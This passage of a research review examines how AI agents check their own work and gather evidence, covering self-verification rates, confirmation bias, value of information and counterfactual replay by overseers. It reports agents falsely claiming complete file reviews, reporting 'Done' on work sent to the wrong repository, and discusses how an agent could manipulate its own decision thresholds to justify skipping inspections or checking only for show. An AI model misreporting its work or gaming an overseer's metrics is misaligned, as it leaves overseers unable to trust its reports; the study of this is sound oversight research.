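Two other experiments rewarded related behaviour. *Can LLM Infer Risk Information From MCP Server System Logs?* (2025) rewarded a model for naming the right type of risk in system logs, again with known answers, and the model reached 83% accuracy. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to score how adequately a model reasoned about the dangers of a request. But a second reward scored the final response, so the better refusals the paper reports can't be credited to the written reasoning alone.

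None of these experiments rewarded an agent for a risk register that has no known correct answers and then examined its decisions, so applying the results from medical and science rubrics to risk registers is an inference. It is fairly safe to expect generic entries, because a stock warning takes one sentence in any field and verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in both fields tested. The effect on decisions is harder to predict. An agent could list generic risks with little effort and still inspect the supplier, but the rubric gives it no reason to if the list alone earns full marks.

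## How often agents' own checks find and correct errors

Agents also check their own work before submitting it, and these checks become part of the diligence record. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often such checks find real errors. They ran ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands in a terminal. A scoring program tests whether each result is correct. In one task, the agent has to complete an unfinished mathematical proof so that it compiles.

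The scoring program normally runs only on the final result, so Luo and colleagues had to reconstruct what each agent had before it started checking. Three language models read every run and marked the command after which the agent first had a complete solution, right or wrong. They also labeled whether the agent's first round of checks exposed an error. The researchers replayed the recorded commands in a fresh environment up to the first complete solution and ran the scoring program on it. On 20 runs with hand-corrected labels, the models' labels matched the corrected ones in 77% to 87% of cases, so the results below are somewhat uncertain.

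The agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions, although their basic instructions didn't call for it. However, the study's definition of a check is broad enough to include listing a directory to see whether a file exists.

### Out of 100 wrong solutions

On average, the first round of checks exposed an error in 61.4% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.4% of the solutions with an exposed error. Out of 100 wrong first solutions, then:

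- about 39 got through the first round without any sign of an error
- about 30 showed an error, and the agent ended with a correct solution
- about 31 showed an error and stayed wrong.

The published figures for the last group don't separate two kinds of failure. The study counts an error as detected if it was visible in the output, even if the agent overlooked it. Some of these agents must have understood the problem and been unable to fix it, while others may have ignored the output.

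Checking still raised accuracy substantially, from 31.9% for first solutions to 57.3% for final ones. The average gain was 25.4 points, and every agent gained at least 14.6. Agents that checked only for show would not have improved this much. Since about 68 in 100 first solutions were wrong, the average gain is roughly 37 corrections per 100 wrong solutions. That is more than the 30 repairs counted above, probably because agents caught more errors in later rounds, which the detection rate excludes.

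Stronger agents exposed a smaller share of their errors but repaired a larger share. Per 100 wrong solutions, GPT-5.5 exposed an error in about 50 and repaired 37, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B exposed 70 and repaired 16. Stronger agents probably expose fewer of their errors because they avoid obvious mistakes, and the ones they still make are harder to spot.

### What a passed check is worth

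Of the solutions that passed the agent's own check, 51.5% were correct, compared with 31.9% of first solutions. A pass is therefore some evidence that a solution is correct, but an overseer who accepted every reported pass would be wrong almost half the time. A failed check is much more reliable, since 92.7% of the solutions with an exposed error were wrong.

An overseer learns almost nothing from knowing that an agent ran a check, because nearly every agent did so in nearly every run. A rubric that awards points for "tested the solution before finishing" would give them to both right and wrong solutions.

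A wrong solution can pass a check that tests something close to the requirement instead of the requirement itself. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its code and reported "Done". It had uploaded the code to the wrong repository, so the change request the user wanted updated never received it. Another agent tested a program without using its actual services, then gave an assurance that the program would start normally. An overseer who looked up these tests in the log would find that they had run.

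The number of tests an agent writes is also a poor predictor of its results. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared models on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

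These models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions. When they told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it began to do so on 93.2% of tasks. It solved 359 tasks, as many as before, but 27 of them were new and it failed 27 that it had previously solved. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write tests, it read 49% less text and solved 13 fewer tasks. The change in tasks solved was not statistically significant for any of the four models they tested this way. As Chen and colleagues point out, the tests could still be useful, because the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi when it is told not to write them. An agent that writes no test files can also still run the tests that came with the software.

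Models that reason at length often re-examine an answer in writing, without running anything. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most of these reflections confirm the answer the model already had. The share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. Confirming a right answer is a good result, but the models reflected more on easier problems, where there were fewer errors to find. Checks in a terminal may work better because a compiler or a test supplies evidence that the agent didn't write.

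### Tests that could prove a guess wrong

A check can't find an error if every possible result fits what the agent already believes. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this in 1960 by showing people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asking them to find the rule the numbers followed. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "increasing even numbers" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, which fits both the guess and the real rule. Trying 3, 7, 20 also gets a yes, which rules out the guess.

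In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of this game. Each of the 80 games starts with a triple that fits four different rules, one of which is the hidden rule. In each round, the model states a guess, proposes a triple and gets a yes or no, for up to 45 rounds. The researchers measured confirmation bias by dividing the number of proposed triples that broke the model's current guess by the number that fitted it.

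All eleven model configurations proposed more triples that fitted their guess about the rule than triples that broke it. The ratio of breaking to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning was at the low end, with about seven fitting triples for each breaking one. Configurations with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that had helped people. The first was to make the next triple the opposite of the last one in some respect, and the second was to look for two complementary rules instead of one. The paper reports that average success rose from 42% to 56%, which matches the results for the six configurations with extended reasoning. The five that answered directly went from 19% to 25% with the first instruction and from 19% to 13% with the second.

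The improvement shows that these models could choose better tests than they normally did. After the researchers fine-tuned models on tests chosen under the first instruction, the habit persisted without it. When allowed to retry after being told an answer was wrong, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters eventually solved 60% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 33% for the original model.

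The ratio is an imperfect measure of useful testing, though. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B found the rule more often (41% compared with 33%) even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A triple that fits the guess can also refute it if the real rule is narrower than the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which matters less for the mostly broad rules they used. It matters more for checks on suppliers, because an agent that believes a supplier's valves are sound will order a pressure test it expects them to pass, and they can still fail.

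### Searching with a wrong answer in mind

A search agent can fail to find the right document, find it but not open it, or read it and still give the wrong answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tracked each of these steps in 200 small fictional worlds. Each world has a question, three documents that support the right answer, three that support a wrong one, and some unrelated documents. They compared runs in which the user suggested no answer with runs in which the user added, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" (with the wrong name for that world). The agent could make up to eight tool calls before answering.

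The suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Six other models lost 15 to 44 percentage points of accuracy, but not in the same way. Xiao and Yu also tested an instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis. The table shows four of the affected models. "Opened" is the change in how often the agent opened at least one document that contradicted the suggestion, and all figures are in percentage points.

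| Model | Opened, after wrong suggestion | Accuracy, after wrong suggestion | Opened, with added instruction | Accuracy, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −55.0 | −43.5 | +34.0 | +30.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −32.5 | −34.0 | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | −1.5 | −21.2 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −7.0 | −21.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |

GPT-5.6 Luna mostly failed to find the opposing documents. The suggested name appeared in 79% of its queries, up from 14%, and because the search tool matched words, it returned documents about the wrong person. Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing documents but often didn't open them. The instruction led both models to more opposing evidence and more correct answers.

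GLM-5 opened opposing documents about as often in every condition, but its accuracy fell by 21 points after the suggestion and rose by 30 points with the instruction. An overseer who counted opened documents would have noticed neither change. MiniMax M2.5 opened more opposing evidence when told to look for it, but became less accurate. A reward for consulting opposing sources would have reinforced this behaviour despite the lower accuracy.

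Xiao and Yu call the instruction results exploratory. The documents were only about 18 words long, and the search results showed part of the text, so an agent could learn something from a document without opening it. The results also don't show whether the agents were biased towards a hypothesis or deferred to the user.

The study also shows that a record of earlier work can itself make an agent less likely to change its approach. Qwen3-Next changed its approach in 23.5% of runs that began with a record of ten searches along a dead end, compared with 87% of runs that began with ten neutral searches of similar length. The effect was smaller in seven other models, at 4 to 17 percentage points.

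### Reviews that skip the files

Agents sometimes report checks they never performed. The Fortune article *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) relays a second-hand account of a coding agent that reported reviewing 80 files after opening 11. The article cites no systematic measurement of such gaps, but *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides one.

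Twelve models each did up to five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and their final reports were compared with the tool logs. A file counted as read if even one line found only in that file had appeared in the agent's tool results. By this lenient standard, the agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The agent admitted that the review was incomplete in only about a fifth of them.

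Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. When all the lines needed to recognise a defect had appeared in an agent's results, the agent reported the defect 83.2% of the time. Otherwise it did so 1.8% of the time. Agents therefore missed defects mostly because they had not read the relevant lines, and much less often because they had not understood them.

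These rates probably overstate how often agents skip files in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

### Inability, bias or learned performance

An agent may miss an error because it lacks the skill to find it. It may also have the skill but be biased, looking mainly for evidence that it is right. A third possibility is learned performance, where training rewarded the appearance of checking and the agent learned to run checks whether or not they could find anything. Only in this third case would rewarding records of checking have caused the failure.

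None of these studies varied the reward, so none can establish that it is the cause. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports of finished work more than finished work itself, but say that testing this was beyond the scope of their paper. They cite OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI has access to the training, so its explanation is relevant evidence, but it is not a controlled experiment.

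Researchers can test whether inability explains a missed error by giving the agent a check they know it can do. Smyth and colleagues came close to this by confirming that a model reviewing only the relevant files reported every planted defect. They also made sure that each model could take in all the files at once. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) shows models the same error twice, once as someone else's work and once as their own. Many models correct the error only when it is presented as someone else's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models and that appending the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The models must therefore already have had much of the skill they needed to correct their own errors.

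Lack of skill remains a good explanation for many of the failed repairs in the terminal study. The weakest agent repaired 24% of the errors its checks exposed and the strongest repaired 76%, as one would expect if repair depends on skill. Luo and colleagues also improved some agents by training them on a stronger model's demonstrations of checking and repair.

Bias is harder to separate from learned performance, since in both cases the agent has the skill and doesn't use it. Better results after an instruction don't distinguish the two, because an agent that learned to check for show might also check properly when told to. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that models rarely correct themselves if their training examples contain few corrections, so training could also cause the problem without rewarding diligence records.

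The most direct test would compare the same model before and after training on diligence records. Researchers could train one copy with a reward for each logged check and another with a reward for correct decisions, on the same tasks for the same number of steps. Before and after training, they would test each copy on supplier files with 100 planted defects, counting how many it finds in its own review and how many it finds when given the relevant page and asked directly.

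Suppose the original model finds 60 defects in its own review and 90 when asked directly. After training, the copy rewarded for logged checks might run twice as many checks but find only 40 defects in its own review, while still finding 90 when asked directly. That copy still has the skill but uses it less in its own reviews. If the copy rewarded for correct decisions shows no such drop, the reward for logged checks is the likely cause. If the first copy instead finds only 40 when asked directly, training has damaged the skill. If both copies still find 60 and 90, the model's habit of missing 30 defects unless asked directly predates both rewards.

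## Calculating whether an inquiry could change a decision

Planted defects show how well an agent inspects, but only in files where someone already knows the answers. For an ordinary supplier, an overseer has to judge an inquiry by what it could have found. The value of information, the expected gain from choosing after learning an answer instead of before, puts a number on this. In slightly simplified notation, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it as

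VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(y) − V,

where q is a question, y is one of its possible answers and p(y) is the probability of that answer. V is the expected payoff of the best decision given what the agent believes now, and V(y) is the same quantity after answer y.

### What different searches are worth

In the supplier example, V is 20 and a perfect check is worth 60. To value weaker searches, let p be the probability that the supplier is defective. Signing then has an expected payoff of 100 − 400p, so declining becomes the better choice if p rises from the agent's starting estimate of 0.20 to above 0.25.

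Suppose the agent finds ten articles that all repeat the supplier's press release. The supplier would have issued the release whether or not its products were sound, so p stays at 0.20 and the agent signs as before. The search has a value of 0 for the decision, even though it adds ten sources to the diligence record.

Now suppose a cheap test flags a quarter of defective suppliers and never flags a sound one. It raises a flag 5% of the time, and the agent declines. The other 95% of the time the agent signs. Its expected payoff is

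0.8 × 100 − 0.15 × 300 = 35,

so the test is worth 15. A supplier that passes has a defect probability of about 0.158, and a perfect check on that supplier is then worth about 47, down from 60. The value of a search therefore depends on what the agent already knows when it runs it.

### Signals that matter only together

An agent can learn something about a supplier's products and still have no reason to change its decision. Suppose a search for customer complaints turns one up for 25% of defective suppliers and 20% of sound ones. A complaint raises the probability of a defect to

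0.2 × 0.25 / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.20) ≈ 0.238,

which is still below 0.25. If there is no complaint, the probability falls to about 0.19. The agent signs in both cases, so the search is worth nothing on its own.

A second complaint would raise the probability of a defect to 0.281, enough that the agent should decline, if complaints from the two customers are independent among suppliers of the same quality. Asking both customers is worth about 0.55. Asking ten such customers is worth about 3.8, because declining becomes the better choice if four or more complain. Ten independent sources, even weak ones, are worth more than ten copies of a press release, even though both would count as ten sources.

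The effect can be much larger. Suppose the supplier's valves come from one of five batches, one of which is faulty, and the agent knows neither which batch the valves came from nor which batch is faulty. Learning either fact alone leaves the probability of a defect at 0.20. Learning both tells the agent whether the valves come from the faulty batch, so the two searches are worth 60 together, although each is worth 0 alone. An overseer who scored each search separately would give the agent no credit for the first one.

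A weak signal can also help the agent decide whether to investigate further. Suppose a perfect inspection costs 65. It isn't worth buying at the start, when its value is 60, but finding a complaint raises its value to about 71, so the agent should then pay for it. This makes the complaint search worth about 1.35, even though a complaint alone could not change the decision.

### When an inquiry confirms the plan

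A perfect check saves 300 for the one supplier in five that is defective and nothing for the rest. An overseer therefore has to score a check by everything it could have found, weighted by how likely each finding was beforehand, rather than by whether it changed the decision.

On these terms, free evidence can't make a decision worse on average, because the agent could always ignore it. The philosopher and statistician I. J. Good proved this for ideally rational agents in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes how Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson in a neglected 1931 article.

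In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) restate the result for AI agents that ask their users questions. They add that an agent whose choice doesn't depend on its updated beliefs gains nothing from more information. A high value of information therefore means that an inquiry could change the decision, but the agent may still ignore what it finds. An overseer has to check for that by other means, such as counterfactual replay.

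### Information gain is a different quantity

A simpler way to score a search is by its *information gain*, the expected drop in uncertainty (entropy), usually measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Information gain is convenient because it can be calculated without payoffs, but this also means it doesn't measure whether the answer could change the decision. Finding out which of eight equally likely cities has the supplier's head office yields 3 bits, while a perfect check of the supplier's products yields only 0.72.

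Counting only information about whether the supplier is defective excludes the head office, but it still includes inquiries that can't change the decision. For example, if a fifth of sound suppliers and no defective ones hold a certain certificate, an agent that finds the certificate knows the supplier is sound, but it was going to sign anyway. If there is no certificate, the probability of a defect rises only to 0.238, and the agent still signs.

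| Search | Information about the defect (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect check | 0.72 | 60 |
| Test that flags a quarter of defective suppliers | 0.12 | 15 |
| Certificate held by a fifth of sound suppliers | 0.057 | 0 |
| Test that flags a tenth of defective suppliers | 0.048 | 6 |
| Complaint from one customer | 0.002 | 0 |
| Ten copies of a press release | 0 | 0 |

The certificate yields more information than the test below it, about exactly the right question, and is worth less.

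Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that their decision-value method reduces to information gain when they replace the task's reward with a reward for certainty. They compared the two versions on ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. With GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain version gave answers of similar quality but asked noticeably more questions. With a small Llama model, the decision-value version reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, with 5.6 questions per conversation, while the information-gain version asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. The difference in quality is small, so the main benefit was fewer questions. The two measures are fairly close in this task because resolving what the user meant usually also improves the answer.

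### Planning tasks with matched irrelevant facts

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for the facts that matter to a decision. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records. An operator knows the missing facts but answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" yields no new facts. In the main experiments, the operator was a language model calibrated on 79 sessions in which 19 people had acted as the operator.

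Because each task is an optimisation problem, a solver can calculate how much a missing fact matters. A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. The *regret* of a fact h is

Δ(h) = min over plans of max(loss if h is false, loss if h is true).

The regret is the loss the agent risks even with the safest plan when it doesn't know whether h holds. If one plan is best whether or not h holds, the regret is 0 and asking about h can't improve the decision.

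This measure is *minimax regret*, which goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage. Unlike the value of information, it uses no probabilities. In the supplier example, measured in plain payoffs, signing could turn out 300 worse than the best choice and declining could turn out 100 worse, so declining has the smaller worst-case regret, and the minimax regret is 100. It would still be 100 if only one supplier in a million were defective, although a perfect check would then be worth only 0.0003. Minimax regret suits a benchmark with invented scenarios, because nobody knows the probability of events in them, such as a van breaking down. A firm that used it to plan inspections would spend a lot on checking for unlikely problems.

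One task shows why a fact's effect on profit is a poor guide to its relevance. A sweet manufacturer has to choose a candy blend, but its records list outdated prices for glucose syrup and maltose. At the true prices, the best blend earns $2,800. The best blend would earn $3,250 if glucose syrup still cost what the records show, and $5,110 if maltose did. The best blend is the same at either glucose syrup price, so that fact has a regret of 0, and the firm could not have avoided the $450 loss by asking about it. The maltose price changes the best blend and has a regret of 0.093.

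The solver calculates the regret for each missing fact twice, once for an agent that knows only the records and once for an agent that also knows all the other missing facts. In a task about planning door-to-door rides, a rule that no passenger may ride longer than 25 minutes has a regret of 0 in the first case and 0.141 in the second, much like the batch number in the supplier example. The regret for one vehicle's early return to the depot falls from 0.353 to 0.007.

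Many of the tasks also contain *twins*, which are facts of the same form as a relevant one that leave the best plan unchanged in both calculations. The twin of the first vehicle's early return is a similar limit on the second vehicle. An agent that works out which facts could affect its plan should learn more relevant facts than twins, while one that asks indiscriminately should learn both equally often. These are the shares that each model had learned before submitting its first plan:

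| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% |

The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins. This is at best a weak preference for relevant facts, since each model attempted each task once and each share is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The preference disappeared on 17 larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins, so asking more questions didn't make them better aimed.

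The twins are a slightly unfair test because they are labelled by the fact itself, not by whether it was worth asking about. An agent that asks when the second vehicle must be back doesn't yet know that the answer won't affect the plan. If the deadline could have been early enough to change the plan, the question was worth asking. Some of the 32–41% may therefore reflect sensible caution.

This objection doesn't justify missing relevant facts, and every model missed about half of them or more. The first plan was impossible to carry out on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when the models received all the facts at the start, so they could mostly solve the problems once they had the facts.

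Agents could revise a rejected plan up to twice, unlike a firm that has already signed with a defective supplier. These revisions hid much of the difference in how well the agents had asked questions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost none, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections. Tang, Fan and colleagues therefore judge an agent's questions by its first plan.

### Letting an agent decide when to ask

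An agent can also use the value of information while it works, to decide whether another question is worthwhile. In the method that Dong and colleagues propose, a language model supplies the numbers:

1. It assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, such as each of 15 diseases a patient might have.
2. It proposes a few questions and predicts how the patient would answer each one under each disease.
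3. For every possible answer, it estimates the new probabilities and the expected payoff of the best decision.
4. The agent subtracts the cost of asking and puts the question with the highest net value. If none has a positive net value, it stops and decides.

The more common approach is to stop once the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold, whatever the stakes. Dong and colleagues illustrate the difference with two guessing games in which each question takes 0.05 points off the score. Naming the right animal earns 1 point, and naming the right disease earns 10. In the animal game, an agent with a 90% threshold kept asking until question 17, although its guess had been right since at least question 8, when the value-based agent stopped. In the medical game, the threshold agent stopped at question 9 with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The value-based agent continued to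 question 13 and changed the diagnosis to constipation.

Across four kinds of task, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. It did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. In the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a penalty of 0.20 per question, it averaged −0.96, while an agent that never asked questions scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates shouldn't score lower than one that never asks, so the model was probably overestimating how much its questions would help. The model's probabilities were also less reliable for diseases than for animals, and diseases are the closer parallel to suppliers.

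The value of a question also depends on whether the agent can undo a mistake. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user correct a wrong answer, their agent asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer clarifications in total, including the corrections, than the other methods they compared on the same small model. Similarly, if the firm could cancel a bad contract at a total loss of 20 instead of 300, signing unchecked would be worth 76 and a perfect check only 4.

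Both methods look only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In the batch example, an agent that looks one step ahead values each of the two searches at 0, so it skips both and signs. Looking further ahead would fix this, but the number of possible sequences of questions and answers grows very quickly.

### Who supplies the numbers

The calculation is reliable only if its probabilities and payoffs are accurate. An agent that estimates a 5% chance of a defect values a perfect check at 15, so it will skip an inspection that costs 20. If the true chance is 20%, skipping the inspection costs the firm 40 on average. An overseer who checked only the agent's arithmetic would still approve the decision, because the arithmetic is correct.

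Often nobody knows the exact probability, so a range is more honest. Good's result doesn't always hold for ranges. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that agents with imprecise beliefs who follow plausible rules for such beliefs don't always do best to take free evidence. A range can still settle many practical questions. If the chance of a defect is between 10% and 40%, a perfect check is worth between 30 and 75, so an inspection that costs 10 is justified anywhere in that range. A finding that an inquiry is worth nothing is more sensitive to the initial probability. The single complaint is worth nothing when that probability is 0.20, but at 0.22 it raises the agent's estimate past the 0.25 threshold and is worth 0.9.

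The formula also compares only the options the agent has listed. Suppose the supplier would accept a warranty that lowers the firm's gain from a sound supplier to 60 and eliminates the loss from a defective one. Signing with the warranty is worth 48, so asking about it could gain the firm 28. An agent that considers only signing and declining will value that question at 0. *value of information four examples*, on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "small world" assumption of decision analysis, that the model is complete. It gives the example of choosing a career, where listing the options is probably harder than choosing among them. Dong and colleagues also worked with options fixed in advance.

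The risk is greatest when the agent sets the numbers by which an overseer will judge it. Suppose an inspection fails 90% of defective suppliers and 10% of sound ones. A failure raises the chance of a defect to 69%, far above the 25% threshold for declining, so the inspection is worth 46. If the agent instead declares that it will decline only when it is at least 95% sure of a defect, it will sign even after a failed inspection, so the inspection is worth 0 under that rule. The agent can then cite this calculation as its reason for skipping the inspection, or run the inspection for the record and sign anyway.

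If the reward depends on the calculated value of each search, the agent has the opposite incentive. A perfect check is worth the most, 75, when the initial probability is 0.25, and at that probability even the single complaint is worth 3.75. An agent that always claims to be undecided can make almost any relevant search look valuable.

The firm can prevent much of this by fixing the payoffs itself before the agent starts, because the payoffs determine the threshold. With payoffs of 100, −300 and 0, the threshold is 25%. The firm can also compare the agent's stated probabilities with how often suppliers turn out to be defective, although that takes many contracts and the defects may be slow to appear. Ask2Decide avoids the problem because a solver calculates every regret from a complete model of the task that the agent never sees. Nobody has such a model of a real supplier, so someone other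 than the agent has to estimate how likely each search was to expose a defect.

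## Testing whether an agent responds to what it finds

Even a search with a high value of information may leave a particular agent's decision unchanged, and a search that is worth nothing may change it. Suppose four agents each run one search on the supplier and sign if nothing bad turns up:

| Search | What the agent does with a bad result | Could it change a good decision? | Would it change this agent's decision? | Average payoff |
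|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect inspection | Declines | Yes | Yes | 80 |
| Perfect inspection | Signs anyway | Yes | No | 20 |
| Asking one customer about complaints | Declines | No | Yes | 19 |
| Looking up the founding year | Signs anyway | No | No | 20 |

The agent that asks one customer overreacts: it declines after a single complaint, which isn't enough to make declining the better choice. This costs the firm an average of 1 per contract. An overseer who tested only whether agents respond to evidence would rate this agent as highly as the one that acts on the inspection, so the overseer also has to calculate what the search was worth.

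### Three ways to change the evidence

An overseer can test how an agent responds to evidence by counterfactual replay, which restarts a run just before the agent reads the evidence and changes that evidence. For example, the original run might be one in which the agent inspected a sound supplier, read a clean report and signed.

The overseer could delete the report. If the agent can't get another one, the chance of a defect goes back to 0.20, and signing is still the better choice. A careful agent will therefore sign with or without the report, as will an agent that never reads reports. Deleting a bad report is more informative, because a careful agent will then switch from declining to signing.

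The tester can also keep the report but change its content so that the valves fail the pressure test. The careful agent then declines to sign, while the careless one still signs. A reworded report with the same result serves as a control, since it should not change either agent's decision.

The overseer can also plant decisive evidence that was not in the original run, such as a loan hidden in the supplier's accounts that is large enough to bankrupt the company. This tests more of the inquiry, because the agent has to find the loan before it can respond to it.

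| Change to the evidence | Agent that uses evidence | Agent that always signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Signs | Signs |
| Clean report deleted | Signs | Signs |
| Clean report reworded | Signs | Signs |
| Clean report replaced by a failed test | Declines | Signs |
| Hidden loan added to the accounts | Declines if it finds the loan | Signs |

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) applies such edits to a question-answering agent. The agent responded correctly to 92% of paraphrases and failed on about 8%, even though the meaning hadn't changed. In one example, which the paper offers only as an illustration, the agent had named the city where a museum's founder was born. After the passage giving her birthplace was removed, the agent answered that the evidence identified the founder but not her birthplace.

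A replay is informative only if nothing changes except the intended edit. *CITECHOICE* (2026), which studies how the presentation of documents affects citations, replays conversations with live search switched off. A program compares each edited transcript with the original and stops the trial if it finds any undeclared change. It found none in the 452 trials.

### Deleting documents one at a time

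The largest of these deletion experiments is by Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*. Their agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered 1,000 questions from HotpotQA by searching Wikipedia up to four times, reading at most ten paragraphs per search. They deleted each document it read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point. After they dropped the runs that ended in a single turn, 23,322 observations remained.

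They scored each document by what its deletion did to the run. Let a be the drop in the quality of the final answer, q the drop in how well the next query found supporting documents, and e the number of extra turns. Rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 over its observed range gives

U = (a + 1)/2 + (q + 1)/2 + (e + 2)/5.

A document with no effect scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, and a higher score means the document helped. The median document had no effect on any of the three measures.

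Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave each document to a model that saw only the question and that document, and measured how much its answer improved. This improvement had almost no correlation with U (−0.026). They found that 35.7% of the documents did not improve this model's answer but still helped the agent's search, and they call these *bridge documents*.

One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage didn't mention the party, but it identified the governor as Linda Lingle, which gave the agent the name to search for next.

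Looking up a supplier in a company register can also lead to an important finding. The register lists the directors, and a search for one of their names might turn up a previous company that went bankrupt after selling faulty valves. A reviewer who struck out the register lookup as padding would be removing real diligence, and an agent trained on that reviewer's scores might stop looking up directors.

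The 35.7% is an uncertain estimate of how often this happens. Only 3.3% of documents helped the model without context, so nearly every document that helped the agent was bound to count as a bridge document. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that the 35.7% is what two unrelated measures would be expected to produce, not a separate finding. When they judged relevance by two standard retrieval scores instead, the share was 27.2%, but this excluded the 59% of observations on which the two scores disagreed.

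A bigger problem is that the paper reports no control replays to measure how much runs change by chance. The average U was 1.391, slightly below the point of no effect. On average, deleting a document slightly improved the answer and the next query but added 0.13 turns. Deletions that hurt were therefore roughly balanced by deletions that helped, and chance would produce the same pattern. Chance variation in U would also weaken its correlation with any other measure. A document counts as helpful even if deleting it only adds one turn, which would rarely matter to a firm deciding on a contract.

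The warning to reviewers doesn't depend on the exact share. Names and other entities that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for entities found only in irrelevant documents. This result doesn't rely on replay. It doesn't show that bridge documents in particular supplied the names, since a test of that gave conflicting results. But it suggests that, before treating a search as padding, reviewers could easily check whether a name from an apparently useless document appears in a later query.

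### Adding the decisive evidence

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, took the opposite approach and gave agents evidence they lacked. They first asked each model questions without giving it evidence and kept questions it got wrong. Agents built on two of the models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, then searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. In half of the runs, the conversation already contained the model's wrong answer as a tentative guess.

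The agents searched under four conditions: unaided, with a page containing the answer placed first in the first search results, with a neutral passage inserted directly into their context, or with a decisive passage inserted there. The test used only 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. In the first two rows below, the first figure is without the wrong guess and the second is with it.

| Measure | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
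|---|---|---|
| Opened a decisive source, unaided | 24%, 32% | 19%, 8% |
| Opened a decisive source, page placed first | 40%, 36% | 38%, 46% |
| Accuracy gain, page placed first over unaided | 22.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Accuracy gain, decisive passage over neutral | 51.0 points | 22.4 points |

The 10-point gain for Nemotron could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −4 to 25. Even with the page at the top of the list, the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half the runs. An overseer who plants a bad inspection report in the search results and sees no change in the decision may have learned only that the agent didn't open the report.

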